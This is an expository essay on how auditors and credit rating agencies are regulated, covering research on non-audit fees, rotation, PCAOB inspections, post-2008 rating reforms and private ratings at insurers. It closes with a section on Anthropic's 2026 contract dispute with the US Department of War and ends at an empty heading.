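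The first result may also arise partly because fast-growing companies buy more consulting and have more unusual accruals, whatever their auditors do. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, adjusted the accruals for companies' performance and found little support for the original link. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, used fee records from before the Act to test which services were associated with later corrections to companies' accounts. They found no significant link for fees for designing financial systems or for internal auditing, two of the services Congress banned. Companies that bought more tax advice, which Congress did not ban, had fewer corrections.

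The case for the ban therefore rests more on the incentive such fees create, and on how they look to investors, than on measured harm. But these studies compare typical companies, so they would probably miss a few very large clients that an audit firm would do almost anything to please.

### Changing auditors by choice and by rule

Companies that expect a bad audit opinion often change auditors, and they often get a bad opinion from the new auditor too. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, pointed out that opinion-shopping may still have worked, because the right comparison is with the opinion the same company would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing auditors.

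Suppose a troubled company has a 60% chance of a bad opinion if it keeps its auditor and a 50% chance if it switches, while a healthy company that keeps its auditor has a 10% chance. Troubled companies that switch will get bad opinions five times as often as healthy ones that don't, even though switching cut their risk by ten percentage points.

Lennox used data on British listed companies to predict the audit opinion each would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to switch auditors. He concluded that companies would have received unfavorable opinions more often, so their actual decisions helped them. This includes companies that kept an auditor because it was lenient, a kind of opinion shopping that disclosing dismissals cannot reveal. A weakness is that his conclusion relies on predicted opinions that no auditor gave. If managers knew good news that was not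 in the model, such as a loan about to come through, some of the favorable opinions may have been deserved.

Opinion shopping seems to have continued after the American reforms. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition* (Newton and colleagues, 2016) used a similar method and found signs that US companies succeeded in shopping for clean opinions on their internal controls, especially where more audit firms were competing for clients.

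The best evidence on partner rotation comes from China, where the authorities collected companies' profits before and after the audit. The difference shows how much the auditor made managers correct, which outsiders normally don't see. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found more corrections in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. Partners apparently check more carefully when someone else is about to read their files. Because the effect appeared around the change of partner, it is weak evidence about the years in between.

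When a company must change its whole audit firm, the new firm may be more willing to object, but it knows less about where to look. Italy has required firm rotation since 1975, and *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran and colleagues, 2015) found that audited earnings there were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than later on. The PCAOB raised the idea for the United States in 2011 but dropped it after companies and audit firms opposed it and the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid it.

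### Does inspection make auditors stricter?

Some firms stopped auditing listed companies as soon as inspection began. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, counted more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 SEC clients that left the market after the Act. These tended to be the weaker firms, and the auditors who took over their clients were more likely to warn that a company might not survive.

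Isolating the effect of inspection on the firms that stayed is harder, because the PCAOB inspects all of them. Foreign companies listed in the United States, however, often use auditors from their own country, and some governments, including China's, refused to let American inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not, before and after inspections became possible. Auditors open to inspection became more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its controls, and their clients' earnings showed fewer signs of manipulation. The auditors had not chosen their government's policy, which makes this comparison more convincing than one between firms that volunteered for inspection and firms that didn't. Other differences between the countries that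 allowed inspectors and those that blocked them may still have changed over the same years.

More refusals are an improvement only if the clients deserved them. DeFond and Lennox (2017) examined this in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* Section 404(b) of the Act requires auditors of larger companies to give a separate opinion on the company's internal controls. When inspectors criticized more of a firm's internal control audits, the firm later gave more adverse opinions on controls. It gave more of them to companies whose accounts were misstated at the time, which should have received them. The firm's fees also rose, presumably because it was doing more work.

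This is the strongest evidence for any of the post-2002 rules. In both studies, auditors became stricter when someone else read their files, even though their clients still chose and paid them.

### Wirecard and BF Borgers

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had given it clean opinions for about a decade. Rotating audit firms should have exposed this, because a new auditor would have had no past opinions to protect and would have had to check the balances itself. But Germany had used its option to let companies keep an auditor for up to 20 years. KPMG, which Wirecard's board brought in for a special investigation, reported in April 2020 that it could not confirm that much of the company's business was real. After the collapse, Germany withdrew the extension, and in 2023 its audit regulator fined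 EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

BF Borgers was a small Colorado firm with hundreds of listed clients. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of copying old working papers, changing the dates and inventing records of planning meetings. Its work had gone into more than 1,500 SEC filings. PCAOB inspections were meant to prevent this. Inspectors had already reported serious flaws in the firm's audits, yet companies kept hiring it. Some of them probably bought the audit only because the law required one, as in Partnoy's story about meat. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million, and the SEC barred both from practicing before it.

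### Who controls the inspectors

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that included a provision to abolish the PCAOB. According to The Trusted Professional, the Senate parliamentarian found that the provision broke the rules for budget bills, and the Senate passed the bill without it. The PCAOB keeps its legal powers to set standards, inspect audits and discipline auditors, but its leadership and resources have changed a good deal.

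The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Audit firms had objected to proposals under Williams that would have made them look harder for fraud. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. CFO Dive reported that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52% and approved a 2026 budget of $362 million, 9.4% less than the year before. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the PCAOB adopted a $350 million budget for 2027 in November 2026. The SEC has yet to approve that budget, which would be about 12% below the one for 2025.

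Audited companies also pay for the inspectors who review their auditors' work. Of the $306 million in fees the PCAOB is collecting for 2026, listed companies owe $280.3 million and brokers owe the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. But a company cannot withhold its share or choose another inspector. The SEC can cut the budget, as its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) shows, so an audit firm that wants gentler inspections has more to gain from lobbying in Washington than from seeking its clients' help.

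The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Umesh reports that the board now plans to concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. Under that policy, a firm like BF Borgers might escape discipline for a long time, because skipping an audit harms no identifiable investor until a client's accounts turn out to be wrong. However, the SEC has set up its own enforcement unit for accounting and auditing cases, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026).

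### A sudden improvement

The latest inspection results are the best in years. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The figures, from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, cover parts of 780 audits at 143 firms.

| Firms | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
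| Six largest US network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |
| All firms | 38% | 23% |

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, doubts that audits improved so much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have brought the Big Four's rate to between 14% and 17%, not 8%. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% and then to 5%. Kramer puts the odds of that last drop happening by chance at one in 6,000.

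Kramer suspects that firms got findings removed before publication. A firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to challenge it before the board, after which it can ask the SEC for a review. The process is confidential. The year before, the reports on all four firms had the same date. This time Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22, as one might expect if PwC and EY had contested theirs. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, both came from EY. Kramer does not know whether either took part in any decision about the firm, and he admits that his account is speculation based on other speculation.

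The other firms' results count somewhat against him. Rates also fell steeply at smaller American firms, which have much less influence in Washington, so favoritism toward the Big Four cannot fully explain the decline. General leniency would explain the drop at smaller firms, but it should also have lowered the rate for foreign members of the global networks, which rose slightly. Another possible explanation is that the inspectors changed which audits they picked. They choose audits partly for their risk, while Kramer's odds depend on the selection being closer to random. Logothetis said in October that the PCAOB was still working out what had produced the results.

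Corrected accounts may eventually settle the question, but slowly. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the industry's own body, points out that a deficient audit seldom means the accounts were wrong, and that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to a correction. That is reassuring about most deficiencies, but it also means that if inspectors have become more lenient, investors may not find out for years.

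Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to find its risky clients, Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported in April. He thinks this could let them examine more audits, but it would also give the firms some influence over where the inspectors look. A new standard on firms' quality controls takes effect on December 15, 2026, after the SEC approved amendments to it in November, according to Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*. Good internal controls could narrow the gap between what a partner wants and what the firm wants. The original 2024 version required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, but the PCAOB proposed dropping that requirement, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control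 Rules*.

### The SEC's review of the independence rules

The main independence rules of 2003 still stand, though the SEC loosened them somewhat in 2020. Hohl, an SEC official, has described a three-step review, summarized in the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026). The SEC's staff will update their published answers to common questions, then work with the PCAOB on its separate independence standards, and then perhaps reopen the SEC's own rules. A proposal could come in 2027 at the earliest. Hohl has suggested that the PCAOB does not need its own independence rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026).

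SEC Chief Accountant Hohl denies any plan to weaken the rules. *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules* (Ho, 2026) reports that his stated reasons for the review include private equity firms' investments in audit firms and the spread of AI. Hohl also repeated a complaint from one company's directors that the rules left them no choice of auditor. A multinational usually needs one of the largest firms, and if the others all sell it services that an auditor can't sell to its audit clients, none of them can replace its current auditor. A company in that position can hardly threaten to leave, which may make its auditor bolder, but its audit committee can't dismiss a bad auditor either. The company would have more choice if the ban were relaxed or if it bought its consulting from firms it wouldn't need as auditors.

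A different SEC proposal could have a greater effect on what auditors refuse. King & Spalding explain that it would raise the threshold for the category of largest companies from $700 million to $2 billion in publicly held shares and exempt companies outside the top categories from section 404(b). About 81% of public companies would qualify for the lighter rules in the package as a whole. Auditors of newly exempt companies would no longer have to give an opinion on internal controls. DeFond and Lennox found that inspections had made one form of refusal, an adverse opinion on those controls, more common.

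## The rules for rating agencies after 2008 and their effects

Issuers still choose and pay their rating agencies, just as companies choose and pay their auditors. In 2010 the US Senate voted to stop banks that sell structured securities from choosing their rating agencies, but Congress settled for a study. The reforms that became law rely on registration, disclosure, yearly examinations and the threat of lawsuits.

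### Registration and the 10% rule

The first reform, the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, came before the crisis. Until then, the SEC's staff decided case by case which agencies counted as NRSROs, the ones whose ratings regulators accepted, and few new ones got in. The Act replaced this with an application process. The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* requires an agency to give the SEC its methods, its organizational structure and statistics on how its ratings have performed. The first agencies registered in September 2007, two months after Moody's and S&P began downgrading hundreds of subprime securities.

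The law lets the SEC police conflicts of interest at rating agencies, but according to an SEC summary, it may not regulate how they arrive at their ratings. SEC examiners can check whether an agency followed its published method, but they can't require it to adopt a better one.

One of the SEC's first rules for rating agencies, from June 2007, forbids an agency from rating a client that supplied 10% or more of its net revenue in the previous financial year. The SEC (2026) says it considered this threshold "very high" even then, and thought an agency would struggle to stay impartial toward such a client. The rule would have done little before the crisis, because even the banks that arranged the most subprime deals each supplied less than 10% of a large agency's revenue. It mostly constrains small agencies, which have fewer clients.

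### Fees for preliminary reviews, and data for rivals

In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with Moody's, S&P and Fitch on securities backed by home loans. The agencies would charge a bank for each stage of a review, whether or not it hired them for the final rating. They would also publish lists of the deals they had reviewed, so investors could see when a bank had consulted an agency and then dropped it. Bolton and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement.

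Suppose an agency that used to earn $500,000 for a final rating and $50,000 for a rejected one now collects $400,000 of its fee during the review. An analyst who insists on a larger cushion against losses now risks $100,000 of the agency's revenue on the deal instead of $450,000, though the bank can still take its next deal elsewhere. Nobody can say whether the agreement would have worked, because banks had almost stopped selling new subprime securities by the time it began.

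The SEC tried a different approach to the same problem in an amendment to rule 17g-5 that took effect in June 2010 and works in three steps.

1. An agency hired to rate a structured security lists the deal on a website that other registered agencies can enter.
2. The bank promises to post everything it gives the hired agency on a site of its own, at the same time.
3. A rival agency can use the data to publish a rating that nobody ordered. If it looks at ten or more deals in a year, it must rate at least a tenth of them.

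A bank that picked the most lenient agency would then risk an unwelcome second opinion. Outside checks seemed to work in Gujarat, where a central fund paid for them, and when Egan-Jones, which was paid by subscribers, covered the same companies as S&P. But nobody pays for an unsolicited rating of a mortgage security, and an agency that embarrasses a bank may lose that bank's other business. Agencies have rarely used the data to publish ratings, although they have sometimes published critical comments on deals they did not rate. Before the amendment took effect, the SEC also exempted many deals sold outside the United States, in an order that its *NRSRO Orders and Notices* dates to May 19, 2010.

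### The Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010 as its main response to the financial crisis, has several provisions on how a rating agency runs itself. At least half the agency's directors must be independent, and it must report to the SEC every year on its internal controls. If an analyst leaves to work for an issuer, the agency must review the ratings of that issuer the analyst worked on in the previous year and correct any that the prospect of the job influenced. The SEC must examine every agency annually. The SEC's detailed rules, which it finished only in 2014, also bar sales staff from taking part in ratings.

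Dodd-Frank restricted consulting by rating agencies less than Sarbanes-Oxley had restricted consulting by auditors. Rating agencies can still sell other services to the issuers they rate, as Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* points out, but they may not advise an issuer on how to obtain a particular rating.

The Act also made agencies easier to sue. An investor alleging fraud now needs facts that strongly suggest the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to reasonably investigate the security or to obtain reasonable verification from someone else. Previously, the agency could answer that it had sincerely believed its opinion.

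Finally, Congress told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules, as Partnoy and White had urged. Since 2013 national banks have had to judge for themselves whether a borrower can meet its commitments, instead of relying on published ratings as they had since 1936. At the end of 2013 the SEC took ratings out of its 1975 rule on brokers' capital.

Some evidence suggests that removing ratings from the rules reduced demand for them. Many large companies had ratings from Moody's and S&P and bought a third, usually from Fitch, which could settle whether a bond counted as investment grade when the first two disagreed. *Regulatory Reform, Multiple Credit Ratings and the Quality of the Corporate Information* (Huang, Svec and Wu, 2019) found that after Dodd-Frank companies became less likely to seek a third rating, and that third ratings moved the market much less. One would expect this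 if companies had been buying ratings partly for the regulatory status they gave a bond. However, the biggest agencies kept their customers, and banks and funds can still choose to use ratings.

### What became of the Franken amendment

Senator Al Franken of Minnesota proposed an amendment to create a board, with investors in the majority, that would choose the agency to give each new structured security its first rating. The issuer would still pay for the rating. The Senate approved the amendment 64 to 35 in May 2010, with support from both parties.

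The plan resembled the system that later worked in Gujarat, but the board could also have gone beyond random assignment and given more work to agencies with better records. Opponents warned that investors might take the board's choice of agency as a government endorsement, and that an agency with guaranteed work would have little reason to improve. Rewarding good records would have addressed the second objection only slowly, because it can take years to learn whether the rating of a 30-year mortgage security was right.

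House and Senate negotiators replaced the board with a study, and told the SEC to create an assignment system afterward if it considered one necessary. The SEC asked for comments in May 2011 and delivered the report in December 2012, according to its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*. The staff recommended a public discussion, which the SEC held in May 2013. The SEC has never set up the board or any other system for assigning ratings.

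### The strike of July 2010

Congress removed another of the agencies' legal protections. When a prospectus quotes an expert, such as the auditor of the accounts, US law makes that expert liable for misleading statements in the quoted part, and investors don't have to prove intent. The expert avoids liability only by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds for what it said. An SEC rule, 436(g), had exempted registered rating agencies for almost thirty years. Dodd-Frank repealed the exemption with effect from July 22, 2010, the day after President Obama signed the Act.

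An issuer now needed an agency's written consent to quote its rating in a prospectus, and the large agencies refused to give it. Their fees were small compared with the sums at risk. An agency that earns $500,000 for rating a $1 billion deal would lose money on average if the chance of having to cover the whole amount were more than one in 2,000.

Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out of the prospectus. But SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities, which are claims on pools of debt such as car loans and credit card balances, to disclose in the prospectus any rating on which the sale depended, and investors would seldom buy these securities without one. Public sales of new asset-backed securities stopped, and Ford's finance company postponed a deal.

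The SEC's staff gave way on July 22, the day the repeal took effect, and told Ford's finance company in a letter that they would not object if such prospectuses omitted the rating. The letter covered six months, and in November the staff extended this until further notice. Investors continued to get the ratings from other documents, and the agencies avoided the liability that Congress had meant to impose.

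The agencies objected to the liability, not to any particular deal. They could refuse because regulators and investors required ratings, and because all the agencies refused together, which left issuers no rival to turn to. Auditors accept this liability every time a listed company sells securities. The agencies could reply that an auditor gives an opinion on past figures, while a rating is a forecast that will sometimes be wrong even after careful work. They could still have defended themselves by proving that their work was careful, but that would have meant a trial over many of the bonds that failed.

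### Stricter rules in Europe

The European Union first regulated rating agencies in 2009, moved their supervision to a single EU authority in 2011, and added tougher rules in 2013.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the agency | The issuer | The issuer, which must hire at least two for a structured security |
| Fees | No general limit on what agencies charge | Must reflect costs and may not depend on the rating |
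| Changing agencies | Not required | Every four years, but only for securities built from other securitized debt |
| Investor lawsuits | Investor must show knowing or reckless conduct | Investor must show intent or gross negligence |

Requiring a second rating would not have protected CDO investors before 2008, because most AAA tranches already had two. The rotation rule now applies to few securities, because Europe has largely banned the type it covers since 2019. Investors who sue must prove that the agency broke a specific rule and that the breach affected the rating, which is difficult without access to the agency's files.

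Penalties have been modest. In 2019 the EU authority fined three Fitch companies a total of about €5.1 million. Among other breaches, Fitch had rated companies that had one of its own large shareholders on their boards. American law tried to remove one of the reasons issuers want high ratings, but that reason remains in Europe, where bank capital rules still use ratings.

### Lower ratings that told investors less

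Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared ratings of American corporate bonds before and after the Act. Ratings fell but did not become more accurate. The agencies gave more low ratings to companies that did not default, and their downgrades carried less information.

A stricter rating agency can become less useful. Suppose an agency rates 100 companies as risky and 40 of them default. After a new law, it rates 200 companies as risky and 45 default. It has caught five more failures, but only 22.5% of the companies it rates as risky now default, down from 40%, and another 95 sound companies pay higher interest.

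Dimitrov and colleagues explain their results with a theory by the economist Stephen Morris, in which an adviser suspected of bias protects its reputation by advising in the opposite direction, even when it knows better. The effect was stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had more of a reputation to protect. An agency can be sued for an honest mistake that makes a rating too high, whereas a borrower rated too low has little legal recourse. Dimitrov and colleagues stress that Dodd-Frank greatly increased the agencies' liability.

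The economy was recovering after 2010, so fewer companies defaulted and more warnings would have turned out false whatever Congress had done. Dimitrov and colleagues tried to rule this out and still found the effect. But the years just before the Act include the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, which makes them a poor baseline. They also studied corporate bonds, whose ratings had held up far better than those of mortgage securities. Their study is therefore better evidence of how agencies respond to legal pressure in general than of whether Dodd-Frank fixed the problem that prompted it.

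PCAOB inspections had a better result, since they seem to have made auditors stricter with the clients that warranted it. An inspector can check an audit opinion against the evidence in the file within a year or two. A lawsuit over a rating normally follows a default, and an agency can reduce its risk of being sued by rating every issuer a little lower.

### S&P loses the commercial mortgage market

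In July 2011 S&P withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion commercial mortgage security that Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were about to sell, after finding inconsistencies in how it had applied its model. Investors had already agreed to buy, but the sale collapsed. Banks then largely stopped hiring S&P to rate the main type of commercial mortgage security, which pools loans on offices, shops and hotels.

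Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, studied what followed by comparing S&P's grades with other agencies' grades for the same deals, since several agencies rate most of these securities. S&P eased its standards relative to the others and then won back some of the business. Baghai and Becker conclude that an agency whose reputation has suffered can regain market share by issuing more optimistic ratings.

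S&P became less strict after its reputation was damaged, although on the reputation view it should have become stricter to recover investors' trust. This was presumably because it had to win over the banks first. Banks had good reason to avoid an agency that might withdraw a rating days before a sale, so those that left S&P were not necessarily looking for leniency. But S&P's managers would also have learned from the episode that they can lose a whole market by refusing a rating late, even when the reason is a real error.

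Competition from new rivals may also have made S&P more lenient. In 2011 and 2012 the SEC gave two small agencies, Kroll (KBRA) and Morningstar, temporary exemptions from the 10% rule so that they could expand in commercial mortgage ratings. Both were moving from charging subscribers to charging issuers, and the SEC reasoned that more competition would improve ratings. They arrived just as S&P was trying to recover its business. Comparing the agencies can show that S&P became relatively lenient, but it can't separate the effect of its lost reputation from the effect of the added competition.

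S&P had not been strict before the withdrawal either. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $77 million to the SEC and two states over its commercial mortgage ratings and its monitoring of some older mortgage securities. It also agreed not to rate the main type of commercial mortgage security for a year. The SEC found that in 2011 S&P had publicly described one way of calculating whether properties earned enough to cover their debts while using a looser one. Moody's had departed from its published standard in a similar way before the crisis, but S&P did so after Dodd-Frank became law.

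### What the examiners found

The SEC's examinations have found many breaches. Carrier Management (2013) reported that one of the three large agencies and five smaller ones had failed to follow their own methods. Four smaller agencies had not kept analysts separate from the business side, and all three large ones had inadequate records of rating decisions. The SEC's first three reports did not name the agencies, which limits the damage to an agency's reputation. The PCAOB, by contrast, publishes a separate report on each audit firm.

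The SEC does name agencies when it brings a case. Its *Current NRSROs* lists orders against S&P in January 2015, November 2022 and September 2024. In the 2022 case, S&P paid $20 million because employees who managed client relationships had pressed analysts over the rating of a mortgage security in 2017. S&P reported the breach itself, which suggests its controls partly worked. The 2024 case was one of six against different agencies for failing to keep work messages staff had sent on personal phones and apps. Emails had been some of the best evidence against the agencies in 2008, so missing messages could make commercial pressure harder to prove.

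The SEC's staff published its latest report on the agencies in April 2026. The previous report (SEC, 2025) tracked market shares separately for several kinds of structured security, a sign that regulators are still concerned about competition there. According to the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025), that report also described how agencies were adapting to private credit, which is lending by investment funds and others outside the public bond market.

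### Private ratings at life insurers

Dodd-Frank could remove ratings only from federal rules. States regulate American insurers and still use ratings to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. A life insurer's basic capital charge for a $100 million bond is about $4.5 million if the bond is rated BB and $1.5 million if it is rated BBB, three notches higher.

Insurers increasingly hold bonds with private letter ratings, which the agency gives to the client and a few other parties but does not publish. A Columbia Business School paper put insurers' holdings of these bonds at $46 billion (1.5% of their bond portfolios) in 2018 and $481 billion (12.2%) in 2025, according to *Private Credit: Much Ado About Nothing* (2026), a rebuttal of the paper. The Bank for International Settlements found that insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private ratings for a quarter of their investments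 in 2024, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026).

Private ratings weaken the restraints that Mandel cited in defending the issuer-pays model, because few outsiders can see and check the grade. The insurer that buys the bond also gains from a high grade, as Lucas warned. Sometimes one private equity group both arranges the loan and owns the insurer that buys it, so nobody in the deal wants a stricter rating.

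Confidentiality also has ordinary uses. A private company may not want competitors to read about its finances, and an agency can see information that it could not publish. Whether private ratings are too high is in dispute. In 2024 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state regulators, released research suggesting that private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than public ones. It withdrew the paper after private lenders and newer agencies objected, according to Traders Union's *U.S. insurers face scrutiny over private credit ratings use*. The agencies also accuse one another of commercial motives. Fitch has criticized private ratings, while KBRA competes to issue them.

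The Columbia paper found that insurers later wrote down privately rated bonds more often than public bonds in the same regulatory grade, while agencies downgraded the privately rated bonds less often. If the private grades were accurate, the write-down rates should have been about equal. Insurers more exposed to a 2021 change in capital charges also increased their share of privately rated bonds more, mainly among riskier bonds. This suggests that insurers sought private ratings for lower capital charges as well as for confidentiality.

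High yields are weaker evidence of inflated ratings. A privately rated bond may pay more because it is riskier than its grade implies, or only because it is hard to sell. In *Market Knows Best*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper, Drexler and Polacek (2026) developed a way to separate the two.

Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) reports that certain insurers now refuse ratings from smaller agencies, and some fund managers obtain two ratings for a loan. Regulators have also given themselves a way to overrule an agency. KBRA's *Private Credit* explains that in August 2024 the NAIC authorized its analysts to challenge a rating that they think misstates a bond's risk. The power was due to begin in January 2026 but was delayed, and NAIC (2026) minutes from the summer describe it as operational. The analysts can act only if their assessment differs from the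 rating by at least three notches, so they cannot challenge one they consider two notches too high. In August 2026 the regulators were also seeking more detailed reporting on insurers' private credit, according to Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *NAIC Report*.

The 10% rule has affected Egan-Jones, the agency whose investor-paid ratings once seemed to make S&P more careful. Egan-Jones now advertises itself as a leader in private ratings. In November 2025 an insurance company asked it for an unusually large number of private ratings by the end of the year, which would have raised that client's share of Egan-Jones's revenue above 10%. Egan-Jones asked the SEC for an exemption, arguing that the request was unlikely to recur and that an exemption would help competition.

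The SEC refused in March 2026. It noted that other market participants could not see most of these ratings and so could not raise concerns about them, which increased the risk of undue influence. It had also found in 2022 that Egan-Jones had willfully broken the same rule. Egan-Jones publicly criticized the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026).

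On the same day, the SEC opened proceedings on a separate application by Egan-Jones to rate asset-backed and government securities as a registered agency, which it had been barred from doing since 2013. The SEC questioned whether the firm had the money and management to rate consistently with integrity, and rejected the application in August. Egan-Jones (2026) said it expected to resolve the concerns. The firm remains registered to rate companies and insurers, and the NAIC still accepts its ratings.

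## An AI vendor refuses its buyer: Anthropic and the US Department of War

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its AI model Claude for every lawful purpose. In response, the department declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Two courts have since disagreed about how much of this was legal.

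### The two exceptions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

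Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave its ordinary customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and fire on a target without a human decision. The bans were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically on Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users, or directly see how the department used it.

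In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on a new department platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

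Trump announced the government-wide ban the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. Yet on March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here".

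### What each side argued

The department argues that the elected government should decide how the armed forces use a weapon or a computer system. Voters can remove a government, and Congress can ban a use of AI that it considers wrong. If Congress has not done so, a supplier that imposes its own ban makes military policy without answering to anyone. A commentary in the Washington Examiner, *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race*, compared Anthropic's terms to Boeing selling a fighter jet with a list of things the buyer could not bomb.

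Vague limits could also cause disputes during an operation. A vendor and a general might disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and the general may not have time to argue. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software.

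Anthropic answered that it was not second-guessing military decisions. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail. He thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to use Claude lawfully would protect Americans less than it seemed to.

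Anthropic also said it had never objected to any particular operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had not objected to the one Michael cited. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. This offer is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic was trying to control the military, since a company seeking control would want leaving to be difficult.

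According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, a Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If that was true, the department would have given up little at the time by accepting the two bans. But Anthropic's refusal also looks less urgent in that case, and the two sides seem to have been arguing mainly over who would have the final say if the department changed its mind.

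### OpenAI's deal

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Lawfare reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quickly agreed to supply its Grok model without restrictions. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within about a day of Hegseth's post and claimed three "red lines", against mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

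The wording OpenAI published was looser. Its limit on autonomous weapons applied only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". For example, if department policy requires an officer to approve every strike, the contract bars OpenAI's model from striking without approval. But the secretary could drop that requirement without OpenAI's agreement, and unless a law imposed it, the contract would no longer bar such strikes. The surveillance clause covered only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information.

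In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was criticizing a competitor that had just won the business. One defense of OpenAI's arrangement is that it leaves the rules to elected officials and gives OpenAI grounds to complain if officials break them. OpenAI's promise is still much weaker than Anthropic's, because the buyer can rewrite part of what OpenAI has promised to refuse.

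### Two designations and two courts

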